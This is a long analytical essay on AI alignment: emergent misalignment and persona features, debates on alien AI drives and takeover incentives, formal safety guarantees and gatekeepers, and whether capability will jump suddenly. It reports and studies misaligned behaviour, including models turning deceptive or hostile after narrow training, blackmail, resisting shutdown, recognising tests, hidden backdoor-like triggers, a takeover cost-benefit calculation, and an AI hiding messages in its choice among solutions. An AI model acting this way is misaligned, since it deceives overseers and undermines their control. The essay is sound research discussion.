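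Later work suggests that several features could be responsible for a model's misalignment at once. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher share than bad training had produced. But in the smaller Gemma 2, the three most powerful features produced different characters in response to the same question: one demanded worship, another laid down rules for how men and women should behave, and the third tried to rouse a mass movement. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that bad training also weakens some features, and that reactivating some of these restores good behaviour.

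The resulting behaviour varies too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed substantially on at least one kind of behaviour.

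Susceptibility also ranged from severe in Ministral-3-14B to almost none in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Betley and colleagues had found a stronger effect in more capable models, but that pattern may not be general. The Qwen3.8-27B result may be an artefact, because the training method left much of that model's unusual design unchanged. Some of what looked like misalignment in Ministral may also have been lost ability.

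These experiments suggest that models represent the speaker's character fairly compactly, using several dimensions rather than one. What the character says and does could still depend on a vast number of learned habits. A consistent character is also different from a coherent goal. A model that recommends fraud to one user and praises a dictator to another is consistently nasty, but it isn't carrying out a plan. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour they observed as diffuse and "non-goal-directed".

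Such a compact representation is dangerous because a small fault in narrow training data can affect behaviour that nobody thought to test. A company that trained a model on careless financial advice might end up with one that also lies about medicine. The same compactness can make misalignment easier to correct and detect. Wang and colleagues fully reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 good examples, and the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before ordinary tests did. The success of training Claude on ethical advice may be a benign case of narrow training changing behaviour broadly.

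These directions give only partial control over misalignment. When Nadaf removed them only after the bad training had finished, about two-thirds of the misalignment remained, and editing the weights afterwards did not get rid of it. Domingues and colleagues also cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models that seemed cured passed the standard tests but misbehaved when something in the conversation resembled the bad training.

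### A tangle of alien drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's motives to be messier and stranger than a human villain's. They argue that training rewards behaviour, so an AI ends up with whatever drives happened to produce the rewarded behaviour, much as evolution left people with goals other than reproduction. A superintelligent AI could satisfy its drives in ways that weren't available in training, and few of those ways would involve people. A modest share of resources wouldn't satisfy it either, because among a great many preferences, they write, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", and more matter and energy would always help to satisfy that one.

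This pessimism draws on both views of intelligence: it assumes that an AI's goals are a bag of heuristics, but that the planning that serves them is general and extremely powerful. The argument depends on both assumptions. If the planning were as fragmented as the goals, the AI would be more likely to cause accidents than to take over the world. If the goals were simple and training reliably determined them, developers could hope to choose good ones. Messy goals are therefore reassuring only if the planning is also messy, or if some of the goals protect people, as proponents of shard theory hope.

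The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to the book in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He doubts that the drives will be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Evolution could not have made people care about genetic fitness directly, because for most of history nobody had the concept. Language models learn early, from human writing, what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, so later training can use those concepts. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or playing a familiar kind of character. Emergent misalignment fits this pattern, since the bad training brought out characters that people already know from fiction and politics. However, researchers would find strange motives harder to recognise, and Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI motives will be very strange.

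His main reply is that strange motives needn't be fatal. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless future if it optimised for them hard enough. But he argues that developers can aim for something less demanding: an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Such an AI has to reject certain actions, which it can do without sharing human hopes for the distant future. He compares this with image-recognition programs, which process pictures differently from people. Specially designed images can fool them, but they are reliable enough for many uses.

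Carlsmith also thinks that one open-ended drive is not enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. The AI would have to weigh the gain against its aversion to the methods and the risk of failure. Suppose it values continuing its work at 100, a successful takeover at 105 and a failed one at 0. Even with no aversion to the methods, it would need a better than 95% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would have so many easy routes to power that it would risk and sacrifice almost nothing by taking over. If they are right, even a slight preference for more resources could be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith's reply is therefore stronger for the AI systems of the next few years, which he hopes can help with alignment research, than for a superintelligence.

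An AI that refuses to lie whatever the consequences may seem incoherent, since it might refuse to tell one lie now even if refusing led it to tell five later. Carlsmith answers that such an AI can have consistent preferences at any moment, and that coherence theorems don't require those preferences to stay the same over time. He also doubts that avoiding money pumps matters much for success in practice, compared with qualities such as energy or charm.

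Carlsmith takes a more practical version of the worry seriously. People will want AI systems that pursue some long-term results, such as profits, and any rule against lying or breaking the law will get in the way. This could again lead to patch resistance. For example, an AI that won't lie might mislead people using only true statements. If the AI's motives are alien, people would also find it harder to predict where it thinks a rule stops applying. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AI systems smarter than people, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

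## What can be guaranteed under each view?

People may be able to guarantee something about what an AI will do even if they cannot tell what it is aiming at. A formal guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a system will behave in a certain way, or will do so with a stated probability. Kosoy's regret bounds would be guarantees of this kind about a learner. After training, though, how much developers can prove about what the network learned depends partly on which view is right.

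### Random tests

Testing gives the weakest guarantee. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and testers try *n* inputs chosen at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence, showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion, or 95 years at one test a second. A system that fails on one in a billion requests and handles a billion a day would still fail about once a day.

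The calculation uses no information about the inside of the system, so it works equally well for simple and messy systems. But the limit no longer applies out of distribution, on inputs unlike those in the tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and infers that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. The evidence for this is weak, since a car that failed at exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. The inference also stops holding if people drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

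An AI that recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, breaks the same assumption. So do attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random. Users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

Engineers can show that a system is reliable with fewer tests if they combine parts that fail independently. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 times, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million times. A few thousand tests of each part then replace about three million tests of the pair. But fog might blind both at once, and tests in clear weather wouldn't reveal that.

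### Checking every case

An exhaustive check gives an exact answer, but it is practical only for small tasks. A developer can test a network's addition on all million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 300 trillion years.

Yet people are sure that the schoolbook method adds 20-digit numbers correctly. It handles one column at a time, and a column has only 200 possible cases, because each of its two digits can take ten values and the carry is 0 or 1. Suppose someone has checked that the method gives the right digit and the right carry in all 200 cases. The rightmost column starts with no carry, so it comes out right. It passes the right carry to the next column, which then comes out right too, and so on to the last. Together, the 200 checks and this argument prove that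 the method works for numbers of any length.

The proof is this short because the method repeats one step in every column. A network might instead learn separate rules for each column, as the Sudoku network has separate neurons for each cell. A proof for 20 columns would then need 4,000 checks, which is still trivial. The proof would fail if the rules had irregular exceptions, such as a column that came out wrong only when certain distant digits had certain values. Many rules are therefore less of an obstacle to proof than rules that interact unpredictably. The circuit that adds small numbers in Llama-3.1-8B is regular, but only approximately, which creates a separate problem.

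### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to turn an understanding of real networks into proofs. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, and all worked in much the same way. Each network copied whatever it attended to, and it attended far more to larger numbers. On average, a number got about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

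The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Three of them show the trade-off:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs the network on all 16.8 million lists | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate pathways | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole explanation of how the network works | about 2 million | 70.2% |

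The second proof uses the fact that attention blends its inputs. For example, the list 12, 50, 7, 30 is a mixture of lists made of 50, 30 and copies of 12 and lists made of 50, 30 and copies of 7. If a network gives the right answer for both kinds, it must also be right about the mixture. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. The third proof saves more work by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case among them. It needs 67 million times fewer operations than the exhaustive check, but it no longer guarantees a correct answer for nearly a third of the lists, even though the network gets most of those right.

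The explanation behind the third proof is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't cover small leftover values in each network that follow no known pattern. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 leftovers each add 1 to the score of a wrong answer or subtract 1 from it, and the right answer leads by 50. If the signs are as random as coin tosses, the leftovers will overturn the answer less than once in a million times. But someone who can't prove anything about the signs has to allow for all 100 leftovers adding 1, and so can't certify the answer.

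Gross and colleagues ran into this problem. When they approximated several of a network's components separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. This limits how much a simple core would help. The method these networks use can be described in a sentence, but the useful proofs that took the least computation still guaranteed an accuracy about 30 percentage points below the real one.

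Encouragingly, a proof of the same length gave a tighter guarantee when the network fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should yield a proof that is both short and tight. Later work supported this for networks that carry out group operations, such as modular addition, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee without a longer proof.

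*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the method to a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. Before this, researchers had to write a proof by hand for each network and task. The paper instead takes the explanation from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that covers several layers at once, so that one general recipe would work for any network that has one.

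The method follows the error through the layers, each of which passes on the error it receives, perhaps enlarged, and adds some of its own. If every layer can at most double the error and adds 0.01, the limit on the total error is 0.15 after four layers but over 10,000 after 20. For the story-writing model, the method gives informative limits for single layers of neurons but none for the model as a whole.

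Much of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of what the features contribute to a neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. Researchers can therefore make dictionaries that are easier to prove things about. But nobody has a useful proof about the whole model, even though it is thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

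### Proof around the network

Developers can also prove something about the actions they let the AI take, rather than about the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

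Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a water tank. In the world model, an open valve raises the water by 1 to 3 centimetres a minute and a closed valve never raises it. The specification is that the water must stay below 100 centimetres. A verifier can prove that the tank is safe if a simple gatekeeper checks the level every minute and shuts the valve once it reaches 97 centimetres, because water below 97 can't reach 100 before the next check. This guarantee would hold even if the AI had billions of weights and no intelligible method. It would fail if the world model were wrong, for example if rain could add 5 centimetres a minute.

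This approach can therefore work even if the AI is a bag of heuristics. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that it doesn't matter how developers produced the AI, or whether anyone can interpret it. But the part of the world that affects safety has to be tractable. The model of it can be inexact, as long as it includes everything that might really happen. For example, a range of "1 to 3 centimetres" covers many different pumps and pipes.

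People are much harder to model than pumps. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it might be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and intelligible, and that an accurate one would itself amount to AGI. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. However, a wider range leaves fewer actions that the verifier can approve.

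They also give a simple rule for a model that might be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n* over *n* steps. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Such guarantees are much more useful over short periods. After that, the system needs a new proof or must hand over to a cautious backup.

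### Is the world tractable enough?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the three-part design only replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the world model matches the world, and that the time might be better spent thinking directly about what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for anyone to prove things about it.

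Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, used the Perseverance rover as an example. Engineers formally checked the software that landed it on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered bugs in the code, but not the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Dickson's other main example is DNA synthesis. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating years of activity in a human body of roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of activity in a single, unusually simple cell.

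Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody needs to simulate a body. A screening system could check whether any of a virus's proteins might let it into a human cell, and refuse to make the virus if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but such mistakes are acceptable in a cautious rule. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a simpler option, a synthesis machine that provably makes only sequences on an approved list.

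The approved list is the more convincing answer. The verifier can apply it without any knowledge of biology, although a safety board still has to choose the list. Ammann's rule leaves a gap because a sequence can do harm without entering a cell the way a virus does. Dickson mentions that someone might insert it directly with gene-editing tools.

Omohundro also answered the point about weights. The AI has to supply a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper checks only the proof, never the weights. A cunning AI might hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions, so Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only comply or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

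Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI trying to cause harm can choose the plans it rates most likely to work, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's model of the world might also be as unintelligible as the rest of the AI.

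Ammann concedes that the method suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't suit chatbots. It is meant for AI that might be unsafe to talk to directly, but not for AI that could discover and exploit new physics, because no existing world model would include that physics. One critic replied that advocates describe closed, well-understood systems when they argue that the method is feasible, and powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. Another asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology. Ammann's response is to confine such an AI and release only its answers to narrow technical questions. This could be very valuable, but most current uses of AI would still have no guarantee.

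The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out in 2024 to show that AI could run valuable systems under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The programme later cancelled a plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then led the programme, explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway.

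Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for that team has gone into software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

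Proof has its best record in software. In an American defence programme, formally verified components, among them the core of an operating system called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA attributes its change of course to fast AI progress and slow diplomacy, rather than to any failure of the mathematics. But ARIA's programme has ended up close to the area where its critics thought proof would work.

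### Estimates without proof

Christiano's Alignment Research Center is developing his heuristic arguments, which fall between a test and a proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes the basic principle of these arguments, the presumption of independence, which is to treat two quantities as unrelated unless there is an argument that they are related. Mathematicians already reason this way about conjectures they can't prove.

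Suppose someone works out from the weights that a network will misbehave only if 30 conditions all hold, and that each holds for half of all inputs. Presuming the conditions are independent, they multiply 30 halves together and estimate the chance of misbehavior at about one in a billion. Random testing would take billions of inputs to reveal the fault. If someone then shows that ten of the conditions always occur together, those ten count as one, which leaves 21 conditions and raises the estimate to about one in two million. Another argument might raise or lower it again.

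The same presumption deals with the leftovers that make compact proofs fail. A hundred unrelated leftovers of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but a worst-case bound has to be 100. For this reason, Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for heuristic guarantees. However, a heuristic estimate doesn't set an upper limit on the risk. The true risk could be thousands of times higher than the estimate if the conditions are related in a way nobody has noticed.

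The center's researchers want such estimates to beat sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. This is possible for a single neuron of a common type, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow the standard bell curve, calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples instead would typically give an error of about 0.006.

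*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole networks of a basic kind, with layers of neurons but no attention. After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method tracks each neuron's average and how pairs of neurons vary together. For more accuracy, it also tracks relationships among three or more neurons. It treats any relationships more complicated than those it tracks as zero.

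Wu and colleagues proved that in wide networks of fixed depth, when the estimate has to be fairly accurate, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the number of neurons in a layer. The proof assumes a smoother kind of neuron than the usual one. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage was greater for rarer events, which testing handles worst. They hope developers can eventually train networks against such estimates and make catastrophic failures far less likely.

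However, all of these networks had random weights and had learned nothing. A random network is nearly pure noise, so presuming independence is unusually safe. Training creates the relationships between weights that make a network useful or dangerous. To get good estimates for a trained network, researchers would have to find the important relationships and presume independence only for the rest. That would suit networks with a mixture of orderly mechanisms and noise, which is roughly what interpretability researchers have found. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where one is available, but nobody has an exact description of what people will type into a chatbot.

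### Proofs written by AI

Formal proof has always been slow and expensive, but AI is making it faster and cheaper. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the part of the program people have to trust can be only a few hundred lines long. So people can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust at all. ARIA adds that such a check is much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary tests, because the AI's code has to be right in every case, not just the cases the testers thought of.

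Even when proofs are easy to produce, they still need a correct specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. This is easy to fix for sorting, but nobody knows how to specify "don't mislead the user" with the same precision. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people examine them.

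AI weakens one argument against proving things about messy networks, that no person could follow the proof. A computer can check a proof with a billion steps, so it might be possible to prove things about a network made of a million exact rules even if nobody could keep all the rules in mind. But an AI can't find a short proof where none exists, and it can't remove the need to assume the worst about noise.

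Another possibility, discussed by Dalrymple and colleagues, is to use AI to extract the algorithm a network has learned and replace the network with ordinary code, which is much easier to verify. This could be an excellent plan if a compact algorithm accounts for most of what the network can do. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. On the bag-of-heuristics view that doubt is justified, because the code would have to include all the heuristics, along with their gaps and exceptions.

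The choice between the two views matters most for proofs about the network itself, and hardly at all for tests or for proofs around it:

| Kind of guarantee | What it establishes | Simple-principles view | Bag-of-heuristics view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A failure rate below about 3/*n*, for inputs like those tested | Same limit, and a theory of how networks generalise might extend it to new inputs | Same limit, with little reason to rely on it for new inputs |
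| Heuristic estimate | A best guess that new arguments can change | Feasible if a few relationships matter and the rest is noise | Harder, because each relationship that researchers miss can distort the estimate |
| Proof from structure | A worst-case limit over all the inputs it covers | Possible if the leftover error is small or has a known pattern | Possible only if the rules are exact and combine in a regular way |
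| Exhaustive check | The exact error rate on a finite set of inputs | Small tasks only | Small tasks only |
| Proof around the network | A limit on harmful outcomes, if the world model and specification are right | Possible where the world is tractable | Equally possible, since nobody has to understand the AI |

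## Does a simple core imply a sudden jump in capability?

Tests, proofs and gatekeepers take time to develop, so it matters how much warning people get. If AI becomes powerful gradually, researchers can find faults in weak systems and apply what they learn to slightly stronger ones. Kutasov and colleagues did this when they traced Claude 4's blackmail to a gap in its training and tested remedies. If capability jumps, the last systems that people could safely study may be very unlike the first one that can do great harm, and much of the evidence from them will no longer apply. People who expect a simple core have often also expected a jump, but a simple core doesn't obviously imply one.

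### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a small team might reach general intelligence through a few deep insights. Its AI would then improve its own design and far surpass everyone else's within weeks or even hours, an event he called "foom". Part of his evidence was that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon.

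Hanson thought intelligence was mostly a matter of having many good tools and a lot of knowledge about particular things. One project could produce only a small part of this, so he expected AI projects to trade with one another and advance together, as firms do. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era. He thought AI might shorten the doubling time to a month or less, but he expected the gains to be spread widely, as they had been in those eras. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs would have trouble using one another's knowledge.

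Hanson and Yudkowsky each got something right about language models. The models need enormous amounts of content, and a large industry built the models over several years in full public view, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But a single training procedure acquires nearly all of that content, and nobody had to build the tools one by one.

Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is below 1, one improvement grows into a total of 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* stays above 1, the total grows without limit. A small change in the AI could therefore greatly change the outcome. But the argument doesn't depend on a simple core, because a messy AI could also push *k* above 1 if it were good enough at AI research.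 The argument also doesn't show that *k* would stay above 1 once the easy improvements had run out.

### A brain on a gaming processor

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes defends a similar forecast, but he bases it on a "simple(ish) core" that he thinks the human cortex has and language models lack. He guesses that somebody will discover this core in 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows.

Byrnes expects the resulting AI to need only about one gaming processor to match a person, even for its training, and a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². A commenter under the post estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations would cost roughly $200,000. At that rate, 2 × 10²² operations would cost about $13,000.

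Byrnes thinks that once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will be enough to reach superintelligence. By superintelligence, he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models. In calendar time, he expects the new AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run.

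He explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. *AI 2027* predicts that recalcitrance will be high, but that AI systems will supply so much research effort that progress will be fast anyway. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once researchers have the right method, so he predicts a jump even if the AI never works on its own design.

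Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short mainly because language models become useful early by imitating people, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work nearly everything out for itself. He compares such an AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In his view, most of the work went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and it took little more to go far beyond that. A brain-like AI could also run faster than a brain, have more neurons and make copies of itself. Byrnes can't see what would prevent the jump. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in 100,000 existing papers about the brain.

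### What Byrnes infers for regulation and testing

At such a low cost, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Governments would therefore gain only a little by monitoring every large data centre. The dangerous research would consist of small experiments and public papers, and Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate these that the idea isn't worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who are trying to replace those models, since they can present their work as the safer alternative.

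He is equally pessimistic about testing. His best guess is that nobody will deploy the new AI before it becomes superintelligent, and even its developers may hardly use it. Tests of its abilities would also be unreliable, because it would keep learning and might learn to do next week what it couldn't do today. By the time it could help with alignment research, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier. A developer with a long lead and excellent secrecy could slow down deliberately, but he expects this to gain only months. He therefore wants alignment methods and test procedures to be ready while the new AI still looks like a toy.

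The conclusion about regulation depends mostly on the low cost, and the one about testing depends mostly on the short interval, so one could be wrong even if the other is right. The post gives weaker support for the low cost than for the short interval. Byrnes calls the cost a guess based on his opinions about what the brain computes, and leaves the defence of it to another essay.

### Would weaker versions come first?

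Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply. He pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, although developers needed many years to get this far. He expects any new method to go through a similar period in which it works but is inefficient. Developers would run these early versions on huge clusters of processors and combine them with language models. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger system more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor.

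Greenblatt also disputed the lesson from Go. He measured progress in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's abilities vary. He estimated that ten times as much computation raised AlphaZero's strength by two to four standard deviations. Going from a skilled human, two standard deviations above the average player, to a strongly superhuman level of 7.5 would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that matches top people more generally, he expects each tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 38,000 times as much computation, so much of the gain would have to come from better algorithms.

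Byrnes agreed that a brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well. His claim was only about what happens after it first does something language models can't. He also doubted that adding imitation would help. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to repeat it. He compared language models to the Go programs that AlphaGo overtook. Greenblatt answered that if the comparison holds, language models will automate a large share of human work before the new AI appears, a very different situation from a breakthrough in a basement in an otherwise familiar world.

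The interval, as Byrnes measures it, gets shorter as language models improve, because a new method has to do more before it impresses anyone. A method that took 20 years to develop could seem to appear suddenly just because few people had been watching it. That would still be dangerous, since most alignment researchers would have no experience with the method. But anyone who had studied its weak versions could have learned something from them.

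Christiano's version of gradual progress avoids this problem because it is about the economy. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky told him in 2021 that forerunners can exist without mattering much. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so, and earlier reactor experiments hadn't produced much useful power. So forerunners matter only if they are good enough to use or study and come early enough for people to react.

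### Evolution's useful steps

The commenter who imagined 20 separate innovations in the brain also argued that if each one was useful when it evolved, an AI should benefit from having only some of them. A few might produce an AI that is very expensive or comparable to an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could then take years. The commenter conceded that a single innovation might still supply most of the benefit.

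Byrnes replied that an AI without some essential part of the brain would also fail to do anything impressive. A third commenter supported him with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

The argument from evolution is weaker than it first appears, because a step that helped a fish find food may be useless to a software company. But it still gives some reason to doubt Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. He has good reasons to think that a partial brain might not impress anyone, but much less support for the claim that the first impressive version would be nearly complete.

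The leap from chimpanzees to people may not be a good guide either, if it came largely from passing on knowledge. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that almost everything a brain learned used to be lost when the animal died. AI developers already keep what their networks learn, so they can't get the same leap by removing that obstacle.

### Is simplicity enough?

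A simple core doesn't by itself imply a jump. A learner can be simple to describe and still gain abilities gradually as people improve it and give it more computing power. Language models, for example, combine a simple learner with smooth scaling laws. To predict a jump from a simple core, one also has to assume that incomplete versions are of little use and that enough computing power for the complete version is available when people develop it.

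The assumption about computing power is much easier to accept than it was in 2008. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, notes that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up. Having now scaled up, they could quickly give a new method enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. The essay nevertheless predicts that progress will continue at the same rate, because companies will switch methods only when language models stop improving. This is reasonable if the new method is about as efficient as the old one, but if it needed a thousandth of the computation, the same data centres would make the jump larger.

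The essay also gives a rough reason not to assume a new method is far away. If an idea has been dominant for *T* years, a common rule of thumb puts the chance of a comparable successor within the next *t* years at *t*/(*T* + *t*). Transformers are nine years old, so the chance for the next three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%.

Greenblatt put the chance of a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20% before very powerful superintelligence. He gave only about 3% to the basement scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 leading processors goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He said these numbers might change on reflection, but it seems right to estimate jumps and the basement scenario separately, because many things could cause a jump and only some of them would let a small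 group make one with so little hardware.

### The record of 2026

In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to show that an answer can go unfound even when finding it would bring a million dollars and lasting fame. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. The long wait for a proof fits his point that valuable ideas can be hard to find, but the proof is further evidence against his expectation that language models would remain no more than research aids.

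The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is less clear. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI had automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of the production code.

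Those findings are compatible. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it ten times faster. Development then still takes 82% as long as before, because the rest of the work is no faster.

People at the same company have described the situation differently. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026) reported that its co-founder Sergey Brin said that same week that AI development at Google was speeding up and that models had begun to help build their successors. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called such help a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that the AI helps design networks, tune their settings, generate training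 data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

Kavukcuoglu's later statement doesn't refute the October report. Google released three more models in the meantime, and AI could have been a major factor in all of them without speeding up overall progress beyond its earlier trend. Frequent releases also don't necessarily mean that capability is rising quickly. The statement came from an interview and not a measurement, so the report is better evidence for the period it covers. Neither source is enough to establish what has happened since then.

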